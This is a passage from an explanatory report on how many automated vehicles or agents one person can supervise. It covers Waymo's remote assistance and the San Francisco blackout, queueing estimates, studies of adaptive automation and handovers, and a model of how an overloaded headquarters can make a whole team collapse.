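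The Austin incident came after that update, and others followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March 2026. On 9 November, the regulator began examining whether the update was adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. It isn't clear how many involved a remote assistant.

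The NTSB had not determined the cause of the January incident when it published its preliminary report in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. A recording of the assistant's screen and the time of the answer would help distinguish the possible explanations. If the bus's signals were hard to see, the assistant needed a better view or a way to answer "can't tell". If they were plainly visible, the wording of the question and the speed of the reply would deserve more attention.

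## How many machines can one person supervise?

The remote assistant who answered the question about the school bus in Austin was helping one car, but such assistants work in a pool that serves a whole fleet. When several machines need help at once, some have to wait, which uses up part of the time available for a decision. The number of machines one person can supervise therefore depends on how often each needs help, how long the help takes and how long a machine can safely wait.

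### The fan-out estimate

The largest number of machines one operator can control effectively is called the fan-out. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme describe two measurements researchers use to estimate it. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend with it to restore or maintain its performance.

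Suppose a drone can fly for 180 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's time. During those 180 seconds the operator can help six other drones for 30 seconds each. Counting the first drone, that makes seven:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 180/30 + 1 = 7

This is an upper limit. The operator would be busy every second, and each drone would have to need help at the moment the operator finished with the previous one. The operator also needs time to choose a drone and work out what it has been doing. If the drone waits 15 seconds while the operator does this, each request takes 45 seconds of the operator's time instead of 30:

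fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 180/45 + 1 = 5

The second formula works only for waiting that occupies the operator. A drone that waits because the operator is helping another drone takes up none of the operator's time, so that delay needs a separate calculation.

Neither formula measures the quality of the decisions. An operator who approved every proposal in ten seconds without weighing an alternative would have a fan-out of 19 by the first formula. A designer who wants considered decisions has to measure interaction time while operators are weighing alternatives.

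Crandall and colleagues also argue that two averages are too crude to predict how a team of vehicles will behave. They record how each vehicle's condition changes with and without attention, how long operators take to switch between vehicles, and which vehicle they choose next. A simulation built from these records accurately described how people managed simulated search-and-rescue vehicles. They also used it to predict the effects of changing the display or making the vehicles more autonomous.

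### Why delays climb so steeply

Requests for help rarely arrive at even intervals. Two drones may need the operator at the same moment, and then none for a minute. In the table, the two times still average 180 and 30 seconds, but both vary at random, following an exponential distribution, in which most times are short and a few are long. The operator helps one drone at a time and switches between drones instantly. Utilisation is the share of the operator's time spent on tasks.

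| Drones | Utilisation | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 10 s |
| 4 | 53% | 16 s |
| 5 | 64% | 25 s |
| 7 | 81% | 48 s |
| 10 | 96% | 104 s |

The first formula allows seven drones. With that many, a drone waits an average of 48 seconds for 30 seconds of help, even though the operator is idle for almost a fifth of the time. If the drones can't safely wait more than 15 seconds on average, even four are slightly too many.

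A small team limits its own queue, because a drone that is already waiting can't make another request. In a large fleet, a few waiting machines hardly reduce the flow of new requests, and delays climb faster. For one operator with random requests,

average wait = interaction time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

If a request takes one minute on average, the wait is one minute at 50% utilisation, 2.3 minutes at 70%, nine minutes at 90% and 99 minutes at 99%.

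An operator can work through a backlog only in the time left over from handling new requests. Suppose ten minutes' worth of requests has piled up. An operator who is normally busy half the time clears it in about 20 minutes, one who is normally busy 95% of the time needs more than three hours, and one who is always busy never catches up. At 95%, another cluster of requests will probably arrive before the backlog is cleared.

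A few long requests make the delay worse. When the operator is busy 70% of the time and every request takes exactly one minute, the average wait is 70 seconds. If nine requests in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes five and a half minutes, the average length is still one minute, but the average wait rises to almost four minutes. A designer who knows only the average interaction time can badly underestimate the delay.

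### Experiments with several vehicles

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes a 2004 experiment in which people supervised eight, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles. With 16 missiles, operators performed significantly worse and had less situation awareness than with eight or 12, whether events came slowly or quickly. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

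The close agreement doesn't make 16 a general limit. The missile experiment tested only three fleet sizes, with 13 or 14 people in each group, and the limit would be different for machines with a different neglect time. The experiment does show that people can become overloaded even when they only plan and supervise, without steering anything by hand.

Two operators can divide a fleet between them or share all of it. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey had 24 pairs of people search a simulated disaster area with 24 robots. The robots explored by themselves and sent back video, and the participants looked for victims and marked them on a map. In half the pairs, each person controlled 12 robots. In the other half, both people could see all 24 robots and take over any that their partner wasn't using.

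Sharing the robots made no significant difference to how many victims the pairs found, how many they missed or how many errors they made. However, the busier member of a sharing pair reported a lower workload than the busier member of a divided pair, while the less busy members reported about the same. People who shared the robots also spent less time driving them by hand, an average of 1,055 seconds of each 1,500-second session compared with 1,167 for those who divided them. Utilisation was therefore at least 70% and 78% respectively, since these times exclude watching the video and marking the map.

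Gao and colleagues attribute the lower workload to backup behaviour, in which team members help each other do their jobs. They tested this explanation with a simulation that treated the robots as customers and the operators as servers at a counter. When one simulated operator became six times slower, that operator was busy about three times as long as the partner if the robots were divided between them, but only about one and a half times as long if they shared the robots.

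Sharing also has drawbacks. Pairs that shared the robots talked for an average of 178 seconds a session, compared with 53 for pairs that divided them, although the sharing pairs that talked more also tended to make fewer errors. In the simulation, sharing helped only when the work was uneven. If requests came equally from both halves of the fleet and one operator sometimes slacked off, dividing the robots spread the work more fairly. The participants were mostly students working with strangers after 15 minutes' training. Gao and colleagues expect coordination to become harder in larger teams.

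In more recent field trials, one person has controlled far more vehicles. In OFFSET, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2021, a single commander directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles. Researchers at Oregon State University estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors. The estimates often exceeded the level they regarded as overload, but only for a few minutes at a time.

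The commander could manage so many vehicles because one order could direct a whole group. The fan-out formula assumes the operator handles each vehicle separately, so for a swarm it limits the number of groups rather than vehicles. Five groups of 20 drones might be manageable if all the drones in a group need the same decision. If the commander had to approve a separate target for every drone, the limit would apply to individual drones again.

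### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Robotaxi companies supervise larger fleets than those in any of these experiments. In reply to a February 2026 inquiry from Senator Edward Markey, Waymo reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. This ratio is rough because some cars are parked or charging at any given moment, and some agents handle collisions or check whether a car is clean. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities, up from six in Waymo's reply.

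The ratio is possible because the agents only answer requests and don't watch the cars. As an illustration, suppose that each request takes an agent one minute and that agents are busy 70% of the time. They could then handle

70 agents × 60 requests an hour × 0.7 = 2,940 requests an hour

Waymo's agents could handle about one request per car per hour. The cars drive more than four million miles a week, so that is about one request every eight miles. The cars may ask more or less often than that. Waymo's average answer takes seconds, and if each request took 15 seconds, the same agents could handle four per car per hour.

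When a Waymo agent finishes a request, they return to a common pool and take the next request from any car. The next table shows the benefit of pooling, again assuming random requests that last one minute on average.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one agent with a separate queue | Average wait, 70 agents with a shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 minutes | under 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
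| 95% | 19 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 99% | 99 minutes | 77 seconds |

With 70 agents at 70% utilisation, only about one request in 300 has to wait. Waymo's real pool is less flexible because each request can go only to agents with the right certification.

In a large pool, waits also stay close to zero until almost every agent is busy, so a company that monitors only its response times may not notice how little capacity it has left. Tracking how busy the staff are in real time is safer. Zoox says in its letter that it does this for its remote staff, and that if necessary it brings in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

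### How much the signal delay matters

Senator Edward J. Markey also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. His office found typical one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. May Mobility's delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but could reach 500.

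The senator's report treats these differences as a serious safety risk. When the agent only advises a car that drives itself, they matter less than the time the agent takes to respond. Using an agent in the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second to the round trip, while reading the scene and choosing an answer takes seconds. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 2.7 metres in a fifth of a second and 40 metres in three seconds, so the scene is much more likely to change while the agent is thinking than during the added delay. In either case, the car has to check that the advice is still safe.

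Latency matters more when someone drives the car remotely, because every steering correction arrives late. Tesla says its staff can do this as a last resort, at up to ten miles an hour. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla and Aurora, a self-driving truck company, gave no latency figures.

### What the companies withheld

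All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles, calling both figures confidential business information. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of the time a company's remote staff are busy, or judge whether it has enough of them, without knowing how many requests they receive, how long each one takes and how both vary through the day.

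Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to using the number to measure autonomy, but a less convincing reason to withhold it from a regulator concerned about staffing, since Waymo itself uses request rates to decide how many agents it needs.

Some companies gave partial figures. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions rose or fell.

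### When every car asks at once

Queueing formulas usually assume that machines need help independently of one another. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

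Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer, so some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

By the commission's definition, the cars could not proceed without outside help in 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of these. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had declined to give the number of stoppages. Waymo released it three weeks later.

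The earlier illustration shows how quickly this can happen. Seventy agents who take a minute per request can answer 70 requests a minute, and at 70% utilisation they receive 49. If a blackout made 600 cars ask one extra question every ten minutes, the agents would receive 109 requests a minute. Within three minutes, about 100 cars would be waiting. If the surge lasted an hour, the agents' average utilisation for the whole day would still be below 74%, so the problem would be almost invisible in the daily figure.

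Stopped cars also create more work. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

Emergency dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo at the same time. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records that they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers to the hotline.

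The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars' design still contributed, because it determined how often they requested confirmation. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was adjusting them to suit its current scale. Missy Cummings, a co-author of the missile and robot studies, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

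In the illustration, keeping utilisation at 70% during the surge would take 156 agents, more than twice the usual number, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is more practical. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars the context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, to act before a backlog builds.

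Some failures that affect many cars at once can't be solved by changing the number of requests or staff. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan, and Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" and said the cars were unable to move (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). If a fault prevents cars from acting on advice, the company has to send people to them, even when remote agents are free.

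## What goes wrong when tasks move quickly between people and machines?

When requests arrive faster than people can answer them, a system can give some of the work to a machine until the surge passes. For example, software might start identifying targets in drone footage when the operator falls behind, then return the job when the workload drops. Task reallocation means moving a task between a person and an automated node while the system is running. Engineers call it adaptive automation when the system does this automatically.

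Moving tasks between people and machines partly answers Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, since an operator who regularly gets tasks back keeps some practice. But whoever receives a task must work out its current state before making a considered decision. If tasks move too often, the operator may spend more effort catching up than the automation saves.

### What triggers a move

The system needs a rule for when to move a task. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), a report for the US Navy, describes four kinds of trigger.

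| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | More targets appear on the radar | The operator may be coping well |
| Performance | The operator misses several changes on a map | The system reacts only after performance has suffered, and an operator who mostly watches gives it little to measure |
| Physiology | Heart rate or brain activity suggests high workload | The system is only as good as its sensors and its reading of them |
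| A model of the operator | Software predicts overload from the tasks in progress | The prediction is only as good as the theory behind it |

Designers can combine these, for example by requiring both a drop in performance and a sign of high workload.

Physiological signals are appealing because a system can read them continuously, even when the operator isn't pressing anything, but they have the same drawbacks here as in setting a time budget. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction*, which covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025, found that models of workload were highly accurate for the people whose data had trained them. Predicting the workload of new people remains difficult. About 28% of the studies also relied on people's ratings of their own workload after the event, so those models learned to predict how much workload people thought they had.

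In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army study, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) considered the physiological approach technically infeasible for now. They instead used a model that scored the workload of each combination of tasks and projected it five seconds ahead. This was possible because the simulator's script listed every coming event, and no real cockpit has such a script.

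### How one limit causes cycling

Suppose a system scores an operator's workload from 0 to 100 and automates a task whenever the score is above 80. The score reaches 85, so the system automates a task worth 20 points, and the score falls to 65. Because 65 is below the limit, the system returns the task to the operator, which raises the score to 85 and causes the system to automate the task again. If the system checks the score every ten seconds, the task moves between operator and system six times a minute, although the situation hasn't changed.

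Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, call this rapid switching automation cycling. They warn that the effort of resuming manual control could push workload over the limit again, and that pilots might find short spells of automation so distracting that they switch the system off.

One remedy is a separate, lower limit for returning the task, which has to be below 60 because the returned task adds 20 points. With a return limit of 70, the system would return the task at 65 and the cycle would continue. With a limit of 55, the machine keeps the task until the operator's score falls below 55, so the score is still below 75 after the operator takes the task back. In general, the gap between the two limits must be larger than the workload the task adds. If resuming the task briefly adds another 10 points of effort, the return limit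 has to be below 50.

Errors in the workload score can restart the cycle even when the gap is large enough. Suppose the true score is 75 after the task returns to the operator, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. About 16% of readings will exceed 80, so a system that checks every ten seconds will wrongly automate the task after about a minute on average. Averaging nine independent readings would reduce the 16% to about 0.1%, but the system would respond more slowly to a real overload.

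Another remedy is a minimum holding time, which Scallen and colleagues call a moratorium. After the system moves a task between operator and machine, it must wait, say, five minutes before moving it again. This stops the rapid switching, and it ends the cycle if the surge passes within that time. If the surge lasts longer and the system still has only one limit, the task returns to the operator too early and keeps their score at 85 for the next five minutes. A holding time works best with two limits, and the operator should be able to override it in an emergency.

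Frame, Boydstun and Lopez (2019), in *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations*, describe a US Air Force design with similar protections. Their software has an upper and a lower workload limit. It also stores the previous arrangement of tasks and returns to it if the team performed substantially better that way, partly to prevent rapid switching between two equally good arrangements.

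In 10,000 simulated runs with four tasks, this software raised the average score from 50% for a person alone to 66%. The simulation gave the person and the machine random skill levels at each task. The better of two random scores between 0 and 100 averages about 67, so the software usually found the better worker for each task. We can learn little from this result about the harm from switching, because the settings Frame and colleagues describe don't include a penalty for each handover.

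### Six pilots and a 15-second cycle

Scallen and colleagues tested very short cycles of switching control between pilots and a machine. Six pilots, who averaged 3,708 flying hours, did three tasks at once in a simulator. They used a flight stick to keep a moving crosshair on a target, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and reset lights and gauges that had gone out of range. The pilots always did the fuel and monitoring tasks by hand, while the tracking task alternated between the pilot and the machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

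The researchers combined the three cycle lengths with three levels of tracking difficulty, so each pilot completed nine conditions of five minutes each. A change in the display showed who was in control. To make sure the pilots kept watching, the researchers had the automation fail 10% of the time and return the task early.

| Measure | Effect of cycle length |
|---|---|
| Tracking error over all manual periods | Significantly lower with 15-second cycles than with 60-second cycles |
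| Tracking error in the first 15 seconds after a handover | None found |
| Fuel management and monitoring | None found over the full five minutes |
| Pilots' ratings of time pressure and mental effort | Highest with 15-second cycles, but just short of statistical significance |

The pilots in Scallen and colleagues' study tracked best with the shortest cycles, and the other two tasks did not suffer overall. These measurements don't support the abstract's conclusion that excessively short cycles disrupt performance. In their discussion, the researchers acknowledge that the data did not support their expectation that short cycles would be distracting.

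The results don't show that short cycles are good either. Each manual period was as long as the automated period before it, so a pilot with 15-second cycles never had to track for more than 15 seconds at a time. Tracking was about equally accurate in the first 15 seconds whatever the cycle length, which suggests it got worse later in the longer manual periods. The advantage of the short cycles may have come entirely from the frequent rests. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary the length of the automated periods while keeping the manual periods the same.

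The best evidence that switching made the task harder comes from the pilots' own reports. Five of them completed a questionnaire after the experiment, and they generally found the switching moderately distracting. Three said that after a spell of automation they could not immediately track to the best of their ability. Together with the effort ratings, these answers suggest that the pilots kept up their performance by working harder, which they might not manage for a whole flight.

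The experiment also tested cycling under fairly easy conditions. The handovers mostly came at regular intervals, whereas a real trigger would move the task when the operator was already overloaded. A pilot resuming the tracking task only had to see where the crosshair was, but someone who takes back a half-finished diagnosis has much more to work out, and 15 seconds may not be enough. The study had only six pilots and no condition without switching, so it can't establish whether rapid cycling is safe or harmful.

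### Slower cycles and systems that don't settle

The US Navy study used much longer periods. Its 24 participants, none of them pilots, did similar tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks in 30-minute sessions. For three of the four groups, the machine took over one task for the middle ten minutes and then gave it back. The fourth group did an unrelated task during that time.

When one task was automated, participants did the other two about 12.5% better on average, even though they also had to monitor the automated one. The benefit was reliable only in the first of four sessions, because participants got better at doing all three tasks by hand. When the automated task returned to manual control, they performed about as well as before the automation.

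That is reassuring about occasional handovers, but the researchers averaged performance over ten minutes. If a participant's tracking error had doubled for the first 15 seconds after a handover, the average would have risen by only 2.5%. The study could easily have missed such a brief disruption, which in a real aircraft might come at a critical moment.

In both experiments, the researchers set the times of the switches. A real system and its operator respond to each other, and they may take a long time to settle. In a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu monitored the level of automation and found no strong evidence that it stabilised within 30 minutes. A shorter test may show only the settling-in period.

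Lagu also compared performance-based triggers with heart-rate triggers, with the system moving either a whole task or part of one. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but combining a heart-rate trigger with partial moves produced nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, so a designer has to choose the trigger and the size of the move together. One possible reason for the extra errors is that a small change in workload hardly alters the heart rate, so the system can't detect whether its last move helped.

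### Does adapting help more than automating?

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, provides the broadest evidence in favour of adaptive automation. It compared adaptive automation with manual control or automation that stayed fixed.

| Outcome | Average benefit, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
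| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

A benefit of 0.35 standard deviations means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of people without it. Triggers based on the operator's state worked best, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent gains. Johnson suggests that people may resent or worry about a machine that takes over as soon as they make a mistake.

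These figures are approximate, and the paper doesn't identify all 35 studies, so other researchers can't check the calculation. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of moving a task at the right moment from the benefit of automation itself. People with adaptive automation may do better than people working entirely by hand simply because a machine does some of the work. Testing whether the timing helps requires a comparison with fixed automation.

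In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), sixteen people supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions, answered radio messages and watched for icons that moved on a map. In some missions, software took over identifying the drone's targets at the halfway point. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map so far.

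In the second half of the mission, people noticed 57.8% of the changes with adaptive automation, 42.9% with fixed automation and 22.6% with neither. The gap between fixed automation and neither is good evidence that automation helped. The gap between adaptive and fixed automation was also statistically significant, but adaptation can hardly have caused it. The software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the fixed ones, so people in the two conditions nearly always had identical help.

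Each mission also had at most one switch, so the task could not cycle between the operator and the machine. These studies are good evidence that a machine can relieve an overloaded operator, but much weaker evidence for moving the task back and forth many times in an hour.

### Losing track during a handover

People are most likely to lose situation awareness when control changes, because they have to work out what the machine is doing while events continue. For example, many drivers who take back control of a car start steering before they have checked a mirror. The risk also exists when the machine takes over a task, since the person may not notice the change or may lose track of the result.

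Vogl and colleagues tested two ways of handing tasks to a machine. In their study, 24 Army aviators each did four simulated flight tasks at once. In some sessions the system took over a task automatically, and in others it suggested doing so and the pilot decided. The pilots understood the situation much better when they made the decision themselves. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less effort checking it.

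A display explaining what the automation was doing, and why, increased the pilots' workload, although the researchers had expected a reduction. The pilots also monitored their other instruments less well. The worst combination was a detailed display with forced handovers. Johnson, by contrast, found that explaining each change generally helped people trust the automation appropriately. A short message that a task has been handed over would meet the most urgent need, with the reasons available on request, as Vogl and colleagues recommend.

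Asking the pilot first means the request arrives when the pilot is already busy, and an overloaded or incapacitated pilot may never answer it. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that a forced handover can be a useful safeguard in such cases.

A handover can also leave it unclear who is responsible for the task. A system that sends a person a message may be unable to detect whether they have read it, and so whether they know they are now in control. If the machine stops working on the problem when it sends the message, nobody is dealing with it until the person responds. It is safer for the machine to keep the task until the person accepts it, as a Level 3 car must keep driving until the driver takes over.

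A different problem arises when a person remains responsible for a task that the machine now controls. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) considered repeated handovers a problematic long-term strategy because each one has drawbacks, and tested a fixed division of labour instead. Twelve pilots flew a simulator, monitored instruments and attacked ground targets. The computer found and identified each target, then either fired or left the firing to the pilot, depending on the version of the task.

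The pilots responded faster to their instruments when they fired the weapon themselves, even though this gave them more to do. Hancock takes this as support for leaving the final decision to the pilot. However, when the computer fired by itself, the pilots had been told to count its successful shots, which may have distracted them from the instruments. The result also doesn't show whether the pilots considered each shot more carefully, because it concerns their speed on another task.

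### When the machine gets there first

A machine can take over a person's work without a formal handover just by being faster. In *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, Goodman, Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which 36 people played a tablet game. A spaceship appeared every two seconds, and the player drew a route from it to a planet of the right colour while avoiding collisions and no-fly zones. In some games, a software agent drew a straight line for any ship the player had left alone for two seconds.

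| Average per five-minute game | Player alone | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First routes drawn by the player | 126 | 23 |
| Routes the player redrew | 22 | 44 |
| Score | 5,802 | 8,043 |

The players supervised the agent and corrected its mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to keep drawing most of the routes and use the agent only when they fell behind. Supervising made sense in the game, since the score rose by 39%. It would be dangerous in a job where the agent sometimes fails badly and the person, after hours of light supervision, has lost the practice or awareness needed to take over, but the experiment did not test this.

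The agent treated two seconds of inactivity as a sign that the player was overloaded, but players working alone took 2.6 seconds on average to deal with a ship. Many inactive players were probably just choosing a ship or thinking about the route. If a system takes over after a period of inactivity shorter than the time people need to decide, it will take decisions away from people who are still considering them, and this will happen most to careful people.

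Slowing the agent down might keep people involved but lower the score. In a simulation based on the game, players drew at most about 20% of the first routes when the agent was as fast as they were, and between 50% and 95% when it was much slower. The score fell as the delay grew. Goodman and colleagues had to assume how players would react to a slower agent, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but does not confirm it.

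### Transfers with no second step

Many systems hand over a decision once, with no plan for what happens if the receiver doesn't respond. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe this problem in their own research group, where each member had a software assistant that arranged meetings. If an assistant couldn't determine whether its user would attend, it asked the user and then waited indefinitely for a reply. The other attendees arrived at the meeting and wasted time waiting for an answer.

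The researchers then told the assistants to decide for themselves after five minutes without a reply, which caused different failures. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Like the system with a single workload limit, it repeated a step that made sense only in isolation, because the rule it had learned took no account of the earlier delays or the nuisance to everyone else.

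Their solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that can pass the decision back and forth and also change the deadline. An assistant might ask the user, postpone the meeting to allow more time, and decide by itself only if there is still no answer. The value of waiting for a person is

expected value = ∫ p(t) [q(t) − w(t)] dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, q(t) is the quality of a decision made then, and w(t) is the loss to the team from waiting that long.

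Suppose a meeting is due to start now. The user's decision would be worth 10 points and the assistant's only 4, because the assistant is more likely to be wrong. The user's response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten minutes. Each minute that the others wait subtracts one point. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts three points, but nobody has to wait in the meantime.

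| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 4.0 |
| Wait for the user, however long it takes | 0.0 |
| Wait five minutes, then decide | 2.4 |
| Postpone by 15 minutes, ask the user, then decide if there is no answer | 5.7 |

The five-minute limit is better than waiting indefinitely but worse than not asking, because the user usually doesn't answer in time and the others have waited for nothing. Postponing is best because it gives most users more time than they need. If postponing lost more than about 4.7 points, the assistant should decide immediately.

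Scerri and colleagues built this reasoning into the assistants, which made thousands of such decisions over several months of everyday use. They report that the assistants consistently made sensible choices about when to ask and when to act, and often transferred control several times when a user didn't respond. They also added rules that let users forbid particular actions, because a calculation based on averages can still go wrong in an important case.

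The naval team's countdown is a one-shot transfer of the same kind if the boats carry out the proposal when nobody answers. A boat that could follow the unknown vessel at a distance while it waited would give the operator more time, but only if the decision can be safely delayed. Estimates of how quickly people respond have to come from busy operators as well as rested ones, because an operator who already has several requests waiting will answer later than average and delay everyone who depends on that answer.

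## How can an overloaded leader bring down a whole team?

A late answer from a busy leader delays everyone waiting for it. A wrong answer can do more damage, because it often creates more work for the leader. If a headquarters sends a patrol to the wrong place, the patrol calls to ask what to do next, and the people who needed the patrol call to ask where it is. These calls leave less time for each later decision, so the headquarters makes more mistakes and gets more calls.

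Hubbard and colleagues, who proposed the S-shaped trade-off between speed and accuracy, modeled this loop mathematically. Their 2016 paper draws on work from 2001 and 2002. In the model, a team can collapse soon after its leader seems to be coping well.

### A headquarters that creates its own work

The model has two layers, a headquarters that makes decisions and field units that carry them out. Time passes in rounds. In simplified notation, the load on the headquarters and the requests from the field follow two equations:

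xₜ₊₁ = u + rₜ₊₁

rₜ₊₁ = K f(xₜ) xₜ

The load x is the number of tasks the headquarters must decide in a round. It consists of u new orders and r requests from the field. The function f(x) is the share of decisions that are wrong, and each wrong decision creates K requests in the next round. The error rate rises along an S-curve:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/b))

In this model, the headquarters decides every task within the round, however many there are, but becomes less accurate as its load grows. Half its decisions are wrong when the load equals a, and a smaller b makes the error curve steeper. In the queueing formulas for robotaxis, by contrast, agents work at a constant pace and requests wait.

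The load is steady when x = u + K f(x) x. A steady load is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away, if

K [f(x) + x f′(x)] < 1, where f′(x) = f(x)(1 − f(x)) / b

The left side is the number of extra requests that one extra task causes in the next round. The extra task may go wrong, which adds f(x). It also leaves less time for every other task, which adds x f′(x) and usually matters more.

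### A brief surge and a small lasting increase

Suppose a = 10, b = 1 and K = 2, and six new orders arrive each round. The load settles near 6.3, and about 2.4% of decisions are wrong. One extra task causes about 0.35 extra requests in the next round and 0.12 in the round after, so the disturbance fades.

The equations have another steady load at about 8.1, but it is unstable because one extra task there causes about two extra requests. A load just below 8.1 falls back to 6.3, while one just above it keeps rising. A single round with about 30% more new orders would be enough to push the headquarters over this threshold.

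| Round | Load after a surge to 8.0 | Load after a surge to 8.2 | Load if orders rise to 6.5 and stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 68 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 6.3 | over 200 | 8.3 |
| 11 | 6.3 | over 1,000 | 11.3 |

A real headquarters would drop tasks or stop working long before its load reached 1,000. The model has no such limit, so the large numbers mean only that the load will not come back down by itself.

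The emergency in the last column is harder to recognize. No steady load exists above about 6.38 orders a round, so 6.5 is already too many. Yet in the first eight rounds the load rises only from 6.8 to 7.9, while the error rate goes from 4% to 11%. Three rounds later, almost 80% of decisions are wrong.

The remedy also has to be more drastic as the load climbs. If orders return to six after the eighth round, the headquarters recovers. After the ninth, that is not enough, but stopping all new orders would still work. After the eleventh, even that fails. At loads above ten, more than half the decisions are wrong and each wrong one creates two requests, so the headquarters creates work faster than it finishes it and has to discard some of the backlog or get help.

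Extra capacity helps at least as much here as reducing the harm from each mistake. Halving K, from two requests per error to one, raises the limit from 6.38 orders a round to 7.05. Raising a by 10% instead raises the limit to 7.26, because the headquarters then gets half its decisions wrong at a load of 11 rather than 10.

A leader might also notice the danger from how long the effects of small surges last. At six orders a round, about a third of the effect remains after one round, but at 6.3 orders, about two-thirds remains. A team that takes longer than usual to recover from ordinary surges may be near its limit even if its error rate still looks acceptable.

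### How overload spreads through a hierarchy

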